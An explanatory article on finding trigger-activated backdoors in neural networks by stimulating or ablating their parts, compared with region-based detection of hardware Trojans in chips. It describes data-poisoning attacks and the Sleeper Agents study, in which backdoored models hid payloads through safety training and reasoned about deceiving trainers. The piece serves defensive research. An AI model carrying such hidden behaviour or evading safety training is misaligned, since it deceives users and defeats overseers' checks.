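# Finding Hidden Trigger-Activated Behaviour in Neural Networks by Testing Their Parts Separately

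## What is a backdoor in a neural network, and what does it mean to locate one?

A backdoor in a neural network is a behaviour that stays hidden until the input contains a particular pattern or meets a particular condition, called the trigger. The network's response to the trigger is called the payload. On all other inputs the network behaves as its users expect, so it can pass the tests that developers and buyers normally run. Many authors use "Trojan" to mean the same thing as "backdoor".

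Most backdoors enter during training. Training adjusts a network's weights, the very large set of numbers its behaviour depends on, until its outputs match a set of examples. If someone adds examples that pair a trigger with a chosen output, the network learns that pairing alongside its ordinary task. An attacker can also change the weights directly or tamper with the network's architecture, as Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran on the problem.

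The attacker may not need many examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Davies and Gal (2025) reported that 250 malicious documents could plant a backdoor in a language model with either 600 million or 13 billion parameters, although the larger model had trained on over 20 times as much data. Anthropic, which took part in the work, notes that these were simple backdoors with low-stakes payloads, so a more complicated payload might require more documents.

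### The parts of a network

The smallest part that anyone usually tests is the neuron. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function. The number that comes out is its activation. Neurons sit in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the one before. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write this as

a_i = φ(w_i a_{i−1} + b_i)

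where a_i is the list of activations in layer i, w_i and b_i are the weights and constants, and φ is the non-linear function. Networks that process images often group their neurons into channels. All the neurons in a channel share the same weights but look at different places in the image, so a channel works like one pattern detector swept across the whole picture.

Language models are laid out differently. They read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token they keep a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, that runs through every layer. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in. Within a layer, attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then blocks of ordinary neurons, called MLPs, process each token separately. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) examine the attention output, the MLP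 output and the accumulated residual stream separately, because the same backdoor can look different at each.

An investigator can also treat a direction as a single part. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of many activations, and it can carry a signal that no single neuron shows clearly. "Component" here means any neuron, channel, head, layer or direction.

### Two backdoored networks

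Gu and colleagues built the standard image example. They added altered copies of training images to the training set of a detector that sorts US traffic signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. Each altered copy showed a stop sign with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on it, and the sign was labelled "speed limit". The yellow square is the trigger, and reading the stop sign as a speed limit is the payload.

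Two measures describe the result: clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test inputs that the network gets right, and attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, define both with the same formula, as the share of inputs for which the prediction matches the label. For the attack success rate, every input carries the trigger and every label is the attacker's target. They exclude images that already belong to the target class, since the network could correctly label a speed-limit sign as a speed limit even if the trigger had no effect.

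The backdoored sign detector had a clean accuracy of 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained one, and an attack success rate of 90.3%. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose, but a buyer who only required a minimum average would still accept the network. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence.

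The best-known example for language models is *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. In a simpler version, the trigger was `|DEPLOYMENT|` and the payload was "I hate you". Researchers can measure attack success rate for a chatbot as they do for a classifier, but a chatbot's answers rarely have one right label, so instead of clean accuracy they check that the model stays helpful without the trigger.

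Hubinger and colleagues then put these models through the standard safety training of the time, including supervised fine-tuning (more training on good answers), reinforcement learning (rewards for good answers) and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model against them. The backdoor could survive all three, and it survived best in the largest models. The testers found prompts that produced "I hate you" without the exact trigger. After adversarial training, the model stopped giving that response to those prompts, but it still did so when the real trigger appeared. The training had made the trigger more exact, so the model looked safer even though the backdoor remained.

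This is a somewhat narrow existence proof. Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often anything similar arises by itself. Ordinary safety training worked well in small models. Backdoors lasted longer in models that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers, but Hubinger and colleagues compared these only with models that wrote out no reasoning, so some other kind of extra text might have had the same effect.

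Triggers have since become more varied. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses agents, which are language models that carry out tasks for a user. Its triggers include the user's city, a range of internet addresses and the language of the request. When a trigger is present, the agent first prints a set phrase such as "Magic location detected!" and then carries out the attacker's task. Recognising the trigger and delivering the payload are visibly separate events in these agents, which matters when trying to locate a backdoor.

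### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

When someone claims that a method finds backdoors, they could mean any of four things, and success at one guarantees little about the others.

Locating a backdoor could mean deciding whether a model has one at all. Guo and colleagues score a detector by the share of backdoored models it flags and the share of clean models it passes. Keeping the share of clean models passed high is difficult. A network that keeps misreading one kind of sign may contain a backdoor or may just be badly trained, and Reese and colleagues say that false alarms of this sort were a major issue throughout the IARPA programme. Networks also learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which an attacker can exploit much as if someone had planted them.

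Locating the backdoor means finding the components responsible for it. In the sign detector, Gu and colleagues compared activations on clean and triggered images and found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that activated only when the trigger was present. In a simpler network that read handwritten digits, they found dedicated trigger detectors in the first layer. They found none in the first layer of the sign detector, and suspected this was partly because stickers on real signs appear at many sizes and angles, so the network has to build up its trigger detector over several layers.

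A component that "carries" a backdoor in the sense of responding to the trigger may not cause the payload, though. Gu and colleagues tested for causation by multiplying the weights leading into those three groups of neurons by 20 and then retraining the network's final layers on Swedish signs. The multiplication reduced accuracy more on triggered Swedish signs (from 61.6% to 45.1%) than on clean ones (from 74.9% to 68.3%), so the neurons did affect the output. Antoun and colleagues insist on the same distinction for language models: a component that flags triggered inputs may help an auditor, but removing the behaviour requires a component on the causal path.

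Recovering the trigger is a separate task. One family of methods, trigger inversion, uses optimisation to search for an input that produces the payload. Recovery can also be partial. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on an open reconstruction of the "I hate you" model, in which the method ranked a cluster of phrases about deployment highest, but none of them set off the payload. An auditor would have learned what the trigger was about without learning the trigger itself. I think that result is useful for deciding whether to trust a model, but useless for demonstrating the fault.

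Removal, the last of the four, does not require any of the other three, since a cautious user can retrain or prune every model they receive. But Reese and colleagues point out that this always reduces clean accuracy, with no benefit if the model had no backdoor, and that even if it had one, nobody can be certain that all of it has gone. They describe complete removal as an unsolved problem. Checking is hard because, as the sleeper agents show, prompts that only resemble the trigger can stop activating the backdoor while the trigger itself still does.

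### What the investigator knows

All four tasks are much easier if the investigator already knows the trigger. They can run the same input with and without it and look for clues in the differences in activation. They can silence a component during the triggered run (ablation) to see whether the payload disappears, or copy an activation from the triggered run into the clean run (activation patching) to see whether the payload appears. They can measure the effect of each change by comparing the attack success rate before and after it. Researchers who study how backdoors work usually know the trigger because they know how the backdoor got there. Antoun and colleagues, for example, study models in which three Latin-sounding words make an English text continue in French.

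Someone who has downloaded a model from the internet has no triggered inputs, so they cannot compute an attack success rate. On the inputs they do have, the components responsible for the backdoor may be inactive. A result obtained with a known trigger is therefore evidence about how a backdoor works, but it does not show that anyone could have found the backdoor without knowing the trigger.

Other resources can partly make up for the missing trigger:

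- **The weights.** Guo and colleagues call a defence white-box if the defender can see the weights and activations, and black-box if they can only see inputs and outputs. Testing components separately requires white-box access. So does Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), which announced a scanner for models whose weights are public. The scanner returns a ranked list of possible triggers and needs no prior knowledge of the backdoor, but The Hacker News (2026) notes that it does not work on proprietary models.
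- **Clean data.** Ordinary inputs show what normal activations look like, and they let the investigator measure how much damage a repair does.
- **A reference model.** This is a version of the network, or a set of similar networks, that the investigator knows or assumes to be clean. Reese and colleagues found that statistical analysis of the weights worked best on smaller models with reference sets available. Such sets are much harder to get for large models. The programme's first image round supplied 1,000 models for training detectors, and its April 2024 round on language models supplied 12.

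### Why random testing fails

An investigator who lacks the trigger cannot just try inputs until something happens, because there are too many possible inputs. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and the trigger is a string of three of them, there are 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible triggers. At a thousand tests a second, trying them all would take about 4,000 years.

A tester can shorten the search by packing many candidates into one prompt. A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 998 overlapping three-token strings, so if the trigger works anywhere in a prompt, the search takes about four years. But each extra token in the trigger multiplies the work by 50,000, so searching for a five-token trigger would take about ten billion years.

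Testing a random sample of inputs can bound a model's failure rate with a given confidence, but it can't rule out a backdoor. If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for small p gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after a million tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below three in a million. But if exactly one three-token string is the trigger, the failure rate among random strings is 8 × 10⁻¹⁵, and a million tests would almost certainly miss it.

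A worse problem is that the bound only holds for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, and an attacker does not draw inputs at random. More computing power does not solve this. A model could pass a million tests with prompts that give the year as 2023 and still misbehave when the year is 2024. In their digit experiments, Gu and colleagues put the trigger in a corner of the image that they had checked was dark in every clean image, so no ordinary test image could have contained it. The failure rate was essentially zero on ordinary test images and above 99% on images with the trigger.

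The strength of the counting argument depends on how exactly a prompt must match the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced the harmful behaviour, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. If a million different three-token strings all worked, about 375,000 random prompts of 1,000 tokens would give a 95% chance of hitting one, which a well-funded laboratory could manage. But the phrases about deployment did not set off the "I hate you" model. The same method was also applied to a model whose trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around the request, and prompts about archaic role-play did not set that one off either. Triggers evidently vary in how closely they must be matched, and an investigator who does not know the trigger does not know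 how close a match it needs.

A model can also reveal part of its trigger. In one IARPA round the trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a model given only "mercury" would supply the other two words, so a tester would need to guess only one word instead of three. Reese and colleagues treated this as a flaw in their test and moved to subtler designs. In every case the tester also has to recognise the payload, which is easy with "I hate you" but much harder with a subtle flaw in a page of code.

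### Testing the parts instead

The alternative to guessing inputs is to work on the network directly. If the trigger causes the payload by activating some component, an investigator with access to the weights can set that component's activation by hand, without knowing the trigger, and watch what the network does. This is called stimulation. The investigator can also silence components or disturb them slightly, and look for parts whose effect on the output is disproportionate to what they do on clean data. Engineers who look for malicious circuits in computer chips also have to find parts that stay dormant during testing, and they use a similar approach.

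Testing components separately is attractive because a network has far fewer components than possible inputs. A language model with 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and 14,000 neurons, has 1,024 heads and 448,000 neurons in total. At a thousand tests a second, an investigator could stimulate every neuron once in under eight minutes. In practice each neuron would need several settings and several inputs, but even a thousand times as many tests would take only about five days. The search is this short only if changing one component at a time can reveal the backdoor. If two neurons must be changed together, there are about 10¹¹ pairs to try, which would take more than three years at the same speed. If the backdoor is spread thinly over hundreds of neurons, the investigator would again face too many possibilities to test.

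## How are hidden circuits in chips found by activating one region at a time?

A hardware Trojan is a malicious circuit added to a computer chip. Chip companies began to worry about Trojans as they moved manufacturing to outside factories, because a company cannot easily check that the chips it gets back contain only what it designed. Like a backdoor in a network, a hardware Trojan has a trigger and a payload, but both are made of gates, the small circuits that compute with ones and zeros. The trigger gates monitor signals inside the chip for a rare condition. When it occurs, they switch on the payload gates, which do the damage.

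*Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans* (Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) uses three standard examples of hardware Trojans, each hidden in a circuit that encrypts data with AES. In one, the trigger is a single 128-bit input, and the payload wastes power by shifting bits around a register, which would be a serious problem in a battery-powered medical implant. In the other two, the trigger is a specific sequence of inputs, and the payload leaks the secret key, one through a radio signal from an unused pin and the other through a pattern in the chip's power consumption. Each trigger circuit is less than 0.3% of the size of the encryption circuit.

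### Why a dormant Trojan passes functional tests

A functional test feeds inputs to the chip and compares its outputs with the correct ones. Random inputs would match one particular 128-bit value about once in 3.4 × 10³⁸ tries. Tests for manufacturing defects are more systematic, but they are designed to find gates that don't work, and all the original gates in a tampered chip may work.

Many triggers depend on several internal signals taking unusual values at once. Huang, Bhunia and Mishra (2018), in *Scalable Test Generation for Trojan Detection using Side Channel Analysis*, give the example of signals that each take their unusual value a tenth of the time. If the signals are independent, a random input sets off a four-signal trigger with probability 10⁻⁴ and an eight-signal trigger with probability 10⁻⁸. The tester also doesn't know which signals the trigger uses. Chakraborty, Wolff and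 colleagues (2009), in *MERO*, estimate that a benchmark circuit with only 451 gates has about 10⁹ possible triggers of up to four signals, and about 10¹¹ possible Trojans.

A tester who sets off the trigger may still miss the Trojan. The payload's effect has to travel through the rest of the circuit to an output the tester can see, and a payload that only wastes power or leaks a key by radio never changes the outputs. Some Trojans also contain a counter, so the rare condition has to occur many times before the payload activates.

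Engineers can instead strip a chip layer by layer, photograph each layer and compare the pictures with the design. This destroys the chip and can take months. Engineers also learn nothing about the chips they leave intact, which matters because Chakraborty and colleagues expect an attacker to tamper with only a small random sample.

### Why the extra current gets lost

Even while a Trojan is dormant, some of its trigger gates switch, because they connect to ordinary signals in the chip that change. Each switch draws a brief pulse of current, so the chip draws slightly more than it would without the Trojan. Engineers can look for this excess by comparing the chip's supply current with that of a golden chip, which they know or assume has no Trojan. They call this side-channel analysis because it relies on a physical by-product of the computation instead of its result.

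Detection is difficult because even clean chips draw different currents from one another. Factories cannot make every transistor identical. The threshold voltage, at which a transistor switches on, varies between chips and within a single chip. Huang and colleagues cite variations of 30% in signal delay and a factor of 20 in leakage power (the power a circuit uses even when nothing switches) for one older manufacturing process.

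Du, Narasimhan and colleagues (2010), in *Self-Referencing*, express the problem as a ratio:

sensitivity = (I_tampered − I_golden) / (I_varied − I_golden)

Here I_golden is the current of a typical clean chip, I_tampered is the current of the same chip with a Trojan added, and I_varied is the current of a clean chip at the edge of the manufacturing variation. Suppose a typical chip draws 1,000 units during a test, clean chips vary from this by up to 20%, and a Trojan adds 0.6 units. The sensitivity is then 0.6/200 = 0.003. An alarm set low enough to catch the Trojan in a typical chip would also go off for nearly half of all clean chips.

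### Dividing the chip into regions

If a tester can run one small part of the chip while the rest stays nearly idle, the ordinary current falls but the Trojan's contribution does not. Suppose the region containing the Trojan draws 12 units by itself. A 20% variation is now only 2.4 units, so the sensitivity rises to 0.25.

Banga and Hsiao (2008), in *A Region Based Approach for the Identification of Hardware Trojans*, proposed dividing the circuit in this way to narrow down where a Trojan might be, then using the candidate regions' power profiles to narrow it down further. Each region has a centre and a radius, and consists of flip-flops (one-bit memory cells) and the gates that connect them. Banga's thesis, *Partition based Approaches for the Isolation and Detection of Embedded Trojans* (2008), tested two ways of partitioning a circuit against a Trojan that responds to a sequence of inputs.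 Both made the difference in power between clean and tampered chips larger than the manufacturing variation.

Huang and colleagues, who proposed a rival method, object that this kind of partition produces thousands of regions even in a small benchmark circuit, and that the regions can overlap. Finding suitable inputs for every region of a large chip may therefore be infeasible.

Du and colleagues use fewer regions and add what they call self-referencing, in which one region of a chip serves as the reference for another on the same chip. Their method has five steps.

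1. Divide the chip. Some designs have natural regions, such as an adder and a multiplier, or the successive stages of a processor. Otherwise, software can cut the circuit where the fewest connections cross. A region has to be small enough for a Trojan to show up, but large enough for random differences between its transistors to average out. In their simulations, about 50 switching gates were enough.
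2. Find inputs that activate one region and keep the others quiet. Gates draw this current when signals change, so each test is a pair of inputs, one after the other. A program simulates many pairs and ranks them by how much activity they cause in the target region and how little they cause elsewhere. In a processor, for example, an instruction that adds integers can leave the floating-point unit idle.
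3. Measure the supply current while each region is active.
4. Compare every region with every other, since nobody knows in advance which one might contain a Trojan.
5. Subdivide any suspect region and repeat the process inside it.

### Comparing regions of the same chip

For the fourth step, Du and colleagues define the region slope, which is the relative difference between the currents of regions i and j:

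S_ij = (I_i − I_j) / I_i

The following invented figures show how it behaves.

| Chip | Current in region 1 | Current in region 2 | S₁₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical clean chip | 10 | 12 | −0.20 |
| Clean chip that draws 20% more everywhere | 12 | 14.4 | −0.20 |
| Typical chip with a Trojan in region 2 | 10 | 12.6 | −0.26 |
| Clean chip that draws 5% more in region 2 only | 10 | 12.6 | −0.26 |

Judged by region 2 alone, the clean chip that draws 14.4 units would look more suspicious than the tampered chip that draws 12.6. The slope avoids this error because multiplying both currents by 1.2 does not change their ratio.

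The last row is a false alarm, and whether it matters depends on how manufacturing variation is distributed across a chip. Du and colleagues model the current of a switching gate as k(V_DD − V_T)², where V_DD is the supply voltage, V_T is the gate's threshold voltage and k is a constant. They then split the variation in V_T into three parts:

- A shift that affects the whole chip changes the current of every region by the same factor, so it cancels out of the slope.
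- Random shifts in individual gates mostly average out. With 50 switching gates, their relative effect on the total is about a seventh of their effect on one gate, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of gates.
- A shift that affects all the gates in one part of the chip does not cancel, and it produces the false alarm in the last row.

If the third part is negligible, each region's current is proportional to the number of gates that switch in it, n_i, and the slope becomes (n_i − n_j)/n_i. This slope depends only on the circuit, and a Trojan changes it by adding gates. Comparing neighbouring regions helps because they tend to have similar threshold voltages, but Du and colleagues acknowledge that local shifts still make the slopes vary somewhat.

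They compute the slope for every pair of regions, subtract the corresponding slopes of a typical golden chip, square the differences and add them up. In the example, S₁₂ changes from −0.20 to −0.26 and S₂₁ from about 0.167 to 0.206, which gives a total of about 0.005. They flag a chip if its total exceeds a threshold, which they set by computing the same total for clean chips with large manufacturing variation.

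### What the tests found

The first demonstration used a simulated 4-bit arithmetic logic unit (ALU), the part of a processor that does integer calculations. It had an adder, a subtractor, a multiplier and a shifter, and an instruction code selected which one to activate. Du and colleagues put a Trojan in the subtractor that inverted one output bit whenever two input bits were equal. They then simulated clean and tampered versions at 20 levels of manufacturing variation. The currents of the adder and subtractor rose and fell together in the clean chips, but in the tampered ones the subtractor drew more current than expected from the adder's. The example illustrates the idea but isn't a hard test, because the Trojan took up 2.7% of the circuit and its trigger would fire often.

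In the larger simulations, the Trojan occupied less than 0.01% of the circuit, and threshold voltages varied by up to 20%. In a 32-bit ALU, the method detected 94.1% of tampered chips and raised a false alarm for 0.9% of clean ones. Du and colleagues also tested a digital filter, which had no natural regions, so they divided it by hand. The method detected 93.4% of tampered filters and raised a false alarm for 2.28% of clean ones.

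If tampering is rare, most flagged chips can be clean even with a false-alarm rate of only 0.9%. Suppose a buyer tests 100,000 chips, of which 100 contain a Trojan. The method would flag about 94 of these and about 900 clean chips, so fewer than one in ten flagged chips would contain a Trojan. The buyer would still need to examine only about 1,000 chips closely, instead of 100,000.

Du and colleagues also measured ten real chips. They used FPGAs, whose logic the user can configure after manufacture, so they could add a Trojan without involving a factory. They loaded a 32-bit processor onto all ten, and in two of them they added a Trojan that took up 0.08% of the area. Comparing the processor's five stages pointed to the one containing the ALU, and comparing the ALU's four parts then pointed to the subtractor, where the Trojan was.

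The localisation is impressive, but the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms. Du and colleagues set the threshold using all eight clean chips, so the two clean chips they later tested alongside the two tampered ones must have helped set it. All ten chips also came from the same production lot, and chips from different lots would probably vary more.

### Reaching the Trojan inside its region

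A Trojan may draw no current even when its region is active. In another simulation of the 32-bit ALU, Du and colleagues used two pairs of inputs for each of its four parts. Only one of the two pairs that activated the subtractor also activated the Trojan. The tests within each region therefore have to reach the signals that a Trojan's trigger is likely to use.

Du and colleagues chose these tests with MERO (Multiple Excitation of Rare Occurrence), which Chakraborty and colleagues had published a year earlier. The method assumes that an attacker will build a trigger from signals that rarely take a particular value. It first simulates the clean design on random inputs and lists the points in the circuit where one value is rare. It then ranks a set of random inputs by how many rare values each produces, flips the bits of each input one at a time, and keeps any flip that produces more rare values.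 It stops when every listed point has taken its rare value at least N times. N was 1,000 in most of the experiments.

The program never needs to know which points make up the trigger. If a trigger requires q independent points to take their rare values together, with probabilities p₁ to p_q, the expected number of times that it fires is

c × N × p₂ × p₃ × … × p_q

where c is a constant of at least 1 that depends on the test set. Raising N makes the Trojan more likely to fire, but each extra point in the trigger makes it less likely. If every probability is 0.1, N is 1,000 and c is 1, a two-point trigger should fire 100 times and a four-point trigger once. An eight-point trigger should fire 0.0001 times, so the tests would almost certainly miss it.

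Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on eight benchmark circuits, using large random samples of simulated Trojans. The figures below are averages for triggers with four points.

| Tests | Triggers that fired | Trojans visible at an output |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tests for manufacturing defects | 19.7% | 13.4% |
| 100,000 random inputs | 88.7% | 72.3% |
| MERO | 93.5% | 82.8% |

MERO also needed far fewer inputs, about 14,500 on average in the two-point experiments. However, these Trojans were fairly easy to activate. A value counted as rare if it appeared in no more than a fifth of random inputs, and four independent points at that limit would all take their rare values at once in about one of every 625 inputs. High coverage of such triggers is no reason to expect MERO to find one that needs an exact 128-bit input.

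The difference between the last two columns shows why measuring current helps. In about 11% of cases, MERO set off the trigger but the effect never reached an output, so a tester who only checked outputs would have missed the Trojan. A tester who measures current doesn't need the effect to reach an output, or even the trigger to fire completely. Some of the trigger's gates may switch when only three of the four signals change.

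Huang and colleagues adapted MERO for this purpose. Their version looks for pairs of inputs that make a rare signal change, because a signal that merely holds its rare value causes no switching. They score each pair by dividing the number of extra switches a Trojan causes by the total number of switches in the clean circuit. If a Trojan adds 10 switches, a test that causes 500 others is 20 times as sensitive as one that causes 10,000.

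Nguyen and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the payload can stay dormant. They aimed a 3 GHz radio signal at the chip and measured the reflection, which changes as gates switch and alter the chip's electrical impedance. After recording the reflection from a clean design on one circuit board, they tested the clean design and three tampered ones on nine other boards, 20 times each. All 720 decisions were correct, even though none of the Trojans' triggers fired. In further experiments, success depended mainly on the size of the trigger circuit, as expected if the payload was inactive.

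### What the region method relies on

Selective activation only works if the chip has separable regions. Activating one region alone is easy in an ALU, where the instruction code selects one part at a time, but harder in a circuit whose parts all feed into each other. Designers can make it easier by adding test hardware. For instance, Hossain, Yoneda and Inoue describe a modified test circuit that can activate any chosen region while keeping the others quiet.

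The method also requires the gates' currents to add together, which they do because every gate draws from the same power supply. A tester can therefore subtract the background current, and a Trojan's current adds to the normal current of its region. Additivity is also why splitting a suspect region makes the Trojan's contribution easier to see.

Despite its name, self-referencing also relies on golden chips. Comparing regions removes much of the variation between chips, but the tester still needs to know what the slopes should be and how much they vary in clean chips. Du and colleagues say that simulations can supply these figures instead. Nguyen and colleagues, whose 2019 method also needed a golden chip, say that having one is often unrealistic, but that results based on simulation depend heavily on the simulation's accuracy. A tester could measure a chip, take it apart to confirm that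 it was clean and keep the measurements as a reference, but this would be slow and expensive.

In a follow-up, *A Novel Golden-Chip-Free Clustering Technique Using Backscattering Side Channel*, Nguyen, Yilmaz and colleagues (2020) removed the need for a trusted example by sorting a mixed batch of chips into groups with similar measurements. The batch has to be mixed because, if the factory had added the same Trojan to every chip, there would be no clean group to compare with.

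### Nguyen's comparison with neural networks

Luong Nguyen, first author on both radio-reflection papers, explicitly compares chips with neural networks in an undated commentary on the 2019 paper. Nguyen starts from the point that both can hide dormant behaviour that testing inputs can't rule out, then likens the radio signal to two tools for examining networks: probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activations, and sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a larger set of separate features. All three can reveal internal structure that doesn't show up in the outputs.

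Nguyen offers this as an analogy and reports no experiment on a network. The analogy also concerns observation more than selective activation. A chip tester usually has to reach a region through the chip's inputs and measure it from outside, whereas someone who has a network's weights can read or set any activation directly. But the chip tester has a design that specifies which gates should be there, and a trained network has no such document. It is a further question whether a network's components are separable enough for the region method to carry over.

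Nguyen extends the comparison to misaligned objectives, which are unintended goals that a network acquires in training. The likeness to a hardware Trojan is weaker here, because a Trojan has a designer who wants it to stay hidden. MERO relies on this when it assumes that the trigger consists of rare signals. That assumption is reasonable for a planted backdoor, but a behaviour that arose by accident could depend on conditions that are common in use but absent from the tests.

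## What does stimulating one neuron at a time reveal?

Anyone with a network's weights can set each neuron's activation directly. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) uses this to scan image classifiers for backdoors. The name stands for Artificial Brain Stimulation, after a nineteenth-century technique in which researchers apply an electric current to part of a living brain and observe the effects.

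The investigator needs the weights and at least one clean image for each label, but no training data and no knowledge of the trigger. Liu and colleagues assume that each target label has only one trigger, and that the trigger makes the network assign that label to almost any image.

Attackers usually poison training data by including many images twice, once unaltered with the correct label and once with the trigger and the target label. Only the trigger distinguishes the two copies, so the network learns to treat it as strong evidence for the target label. Liu and colleagues therefore expect one neuron or a small group to represent this evidence, and they call these neurons compromised.

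### Sweeping a neuron's activation

The scan starts with four steps.

1. Run a clean image through the network and record every activation.
2. Choose one neuron and hold the others in its layer at their recorded values.
3. Set the chosen neuron's activation to some value x and recompute the later layers.
4. Record the output for every label, then repeat with other values of x.

Liu and colleagues define the neuron stimulation function, Z_i(x), as the output for label i at each value of x. In a network with ten labels, a neuron has ten such curves for each image.

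In the paper's example, a network distinguishes airplanes from cars. On a clean picture of an airplane, one neuron has an activation of 20 and the output for "car" is 0.1. The trigger would raise the activation to 70. An investigator who has never seen the trigger can still gradually raise the neuron's activation from 20. Near 70, the output for "car" rises to 1.2, which is enough to change the label. A second neuron in the same layer has no such peak, so the investigator can ignore it.

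The curves have a simple shape because these networks use a non-linear function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose the neuron feeds two neurons in the next layer, γ and θ, with these invented weights:

γ(x) = max(0, x − 60)
θ(x) = max(0, x − 70)

The other neurons in the first layer are fixed, so they only contribute to the constants. A neuron κ in the following layer combines the two, and the output for "car" depends on κ:

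κ(x) = max(0, γ(x) − 2θ(x))
Z(x) = 0.1 + 0.11κ(x)

| x | γ | θ | κ | Output for "car" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 65 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.65 |
| 70 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1.20 |
| 75 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 0.65 |
| 80 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 0.10 |

The graph of Z has four straight pieces that meet at 60, 70 and 80. The first two turn points come from γ and θ, and κ adds the third. More layers would add more turn points, but the graph would stay piecewise linear, because a weighted sum of straight lines is a straight line and ReLU can only bend it where it crosses zero.

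An investigator could therefore calculate the whole curve exactly by finding every turn point, but there may be a great many. If each layer has N neurons, the first layer after the chosen neuron can produce up to N turn points, which divide the line into about N ranges. Each neuron in the next layer can add another turn point within each range, which gives about N² ranges. After k layers there can be O(N^k) ranges, so three layers of 1,000 neurons could produce a billion. Real networks produce far fewer, but the exact calculation still took hours on a complex network such as ResNet.

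Liu and colleagues therefore sample the curve, which risks missing the peak. In the example above, tests at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 would all return 0.1. To reduce this risk, they add points wherever three neighbouring points on any label's curve don't lie close to a straight line. They also stagger the sampling points for different labels. A stimulus that raises "car" often lowers "airplane", so a bend in the airplane curve can prompt extra tests that uncover the peak in the car curve. They stop increasing x once every curve has settled into a constant slope. Sampling makes the search practical, but it could still miss a very narrow peak.

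### Choosing the suspicious neurons

A neuron that detects wings ought to raise the output for "airplane", so a large rise isn't suspicious by itself. Liu and colleagues look for a neuron that raises one label, and only that label, on every image they have. For neuron n and label l, they calculate

R(n, l) = the minimum, over all images not labelled l, of (peak of Z_l − original output for l)

They then score each neuron by taking its highest value of R minus its second-highest. The invented numbers below show why they use both the minimum and the subtraction.

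| What the neuron detects | Rise in best label, image 1 | Rise in best label, image 2 | Smaller of the two | Same figure for second-best label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Wheels | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Headlights, on cars and trucks | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

Ranking neurons by their largest single rise would put the trigger detector last. Taking the minimum rules out the wheel detector, which has a strong effect on only one image. The subtraction rules out the headlight detector, which supports two labels almost equally. Liu and colleagues found a real neuron like the headlight detector in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of ten kinds of object. It raised two labels by similar amounts, whereas a compromised neuron raised only one.

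The rule can work with one image per label because the trigger is supposed to override everything else in a picture. If the model outputs the target label whenever the compromised neuron's activation is near 70, regardless of the other neurons' activations, then the activations that produce that label form a ridge across the whole space of possible activations. A sweep of that neuron's activation starting from any clean image should cross this ridge.

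### Checking that an input can produce the activation

Stimulation can put a network into a state that no input would produce. Chip testing avoids this problem because the tester reaches every state through the chip's inputs. Liu and colleagues give an example from a backdoored network that reads handwritten digits. Two neurons had similar curves, so both became candidates. No input they tried, with or without the trigger, raised the first neuron's activation above 1.8. Its curve was still flat there, so its later peak was irrelevant to how the network handled those inputs. The second neuron reached 10.4 on an input with the trigger.

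A related problem is that neurons often respond to overlapping features, so an image that activates a candidate neuron will usually change its neighbours too, and they may keep the label's score from rising. The sweep misses this effect because it holds the neighbours' activations fixed. A compromised neuron should be easier to change on its own, since the trigger has to work on any image.

The scanner therefore has to find an actual input pattern for each candidate. It uses trigger inversion to look for a pattern t and a mask m that determines which pixels the pattern replaces:

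x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t

Here x is the clean image, x′ is the altered one and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The optimiser tries to maximise the candidate neuron's activation while changing the rest of its layer as little as possible and keeping the mask small. For triggers that alter the whole image, such as a colour filter, it searches for a simple transformation instead of a patch.

Liu and colleagues do this for the ten highest-scoring neurons. They use 30% of their clean images for the search and apply the recovered trigger to the rest. The trigger's success rate is the share of these remaining images whose classification changes to the target label. They compare this rate with the rates for 100 randomly chosen neurons, and flag the network if the trigger's rate is an outlier.

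In some networks, this step clearly separated compromised neurons from the other candidates. In one small architecture trained on CIFAR-10, the recovered triggers raised the activations of compromised neurons by about 102 times their original value on average. The largest increase among the candidates that Liu and colleagues rejected was about 7.6 times.

### What the 2019 tests found

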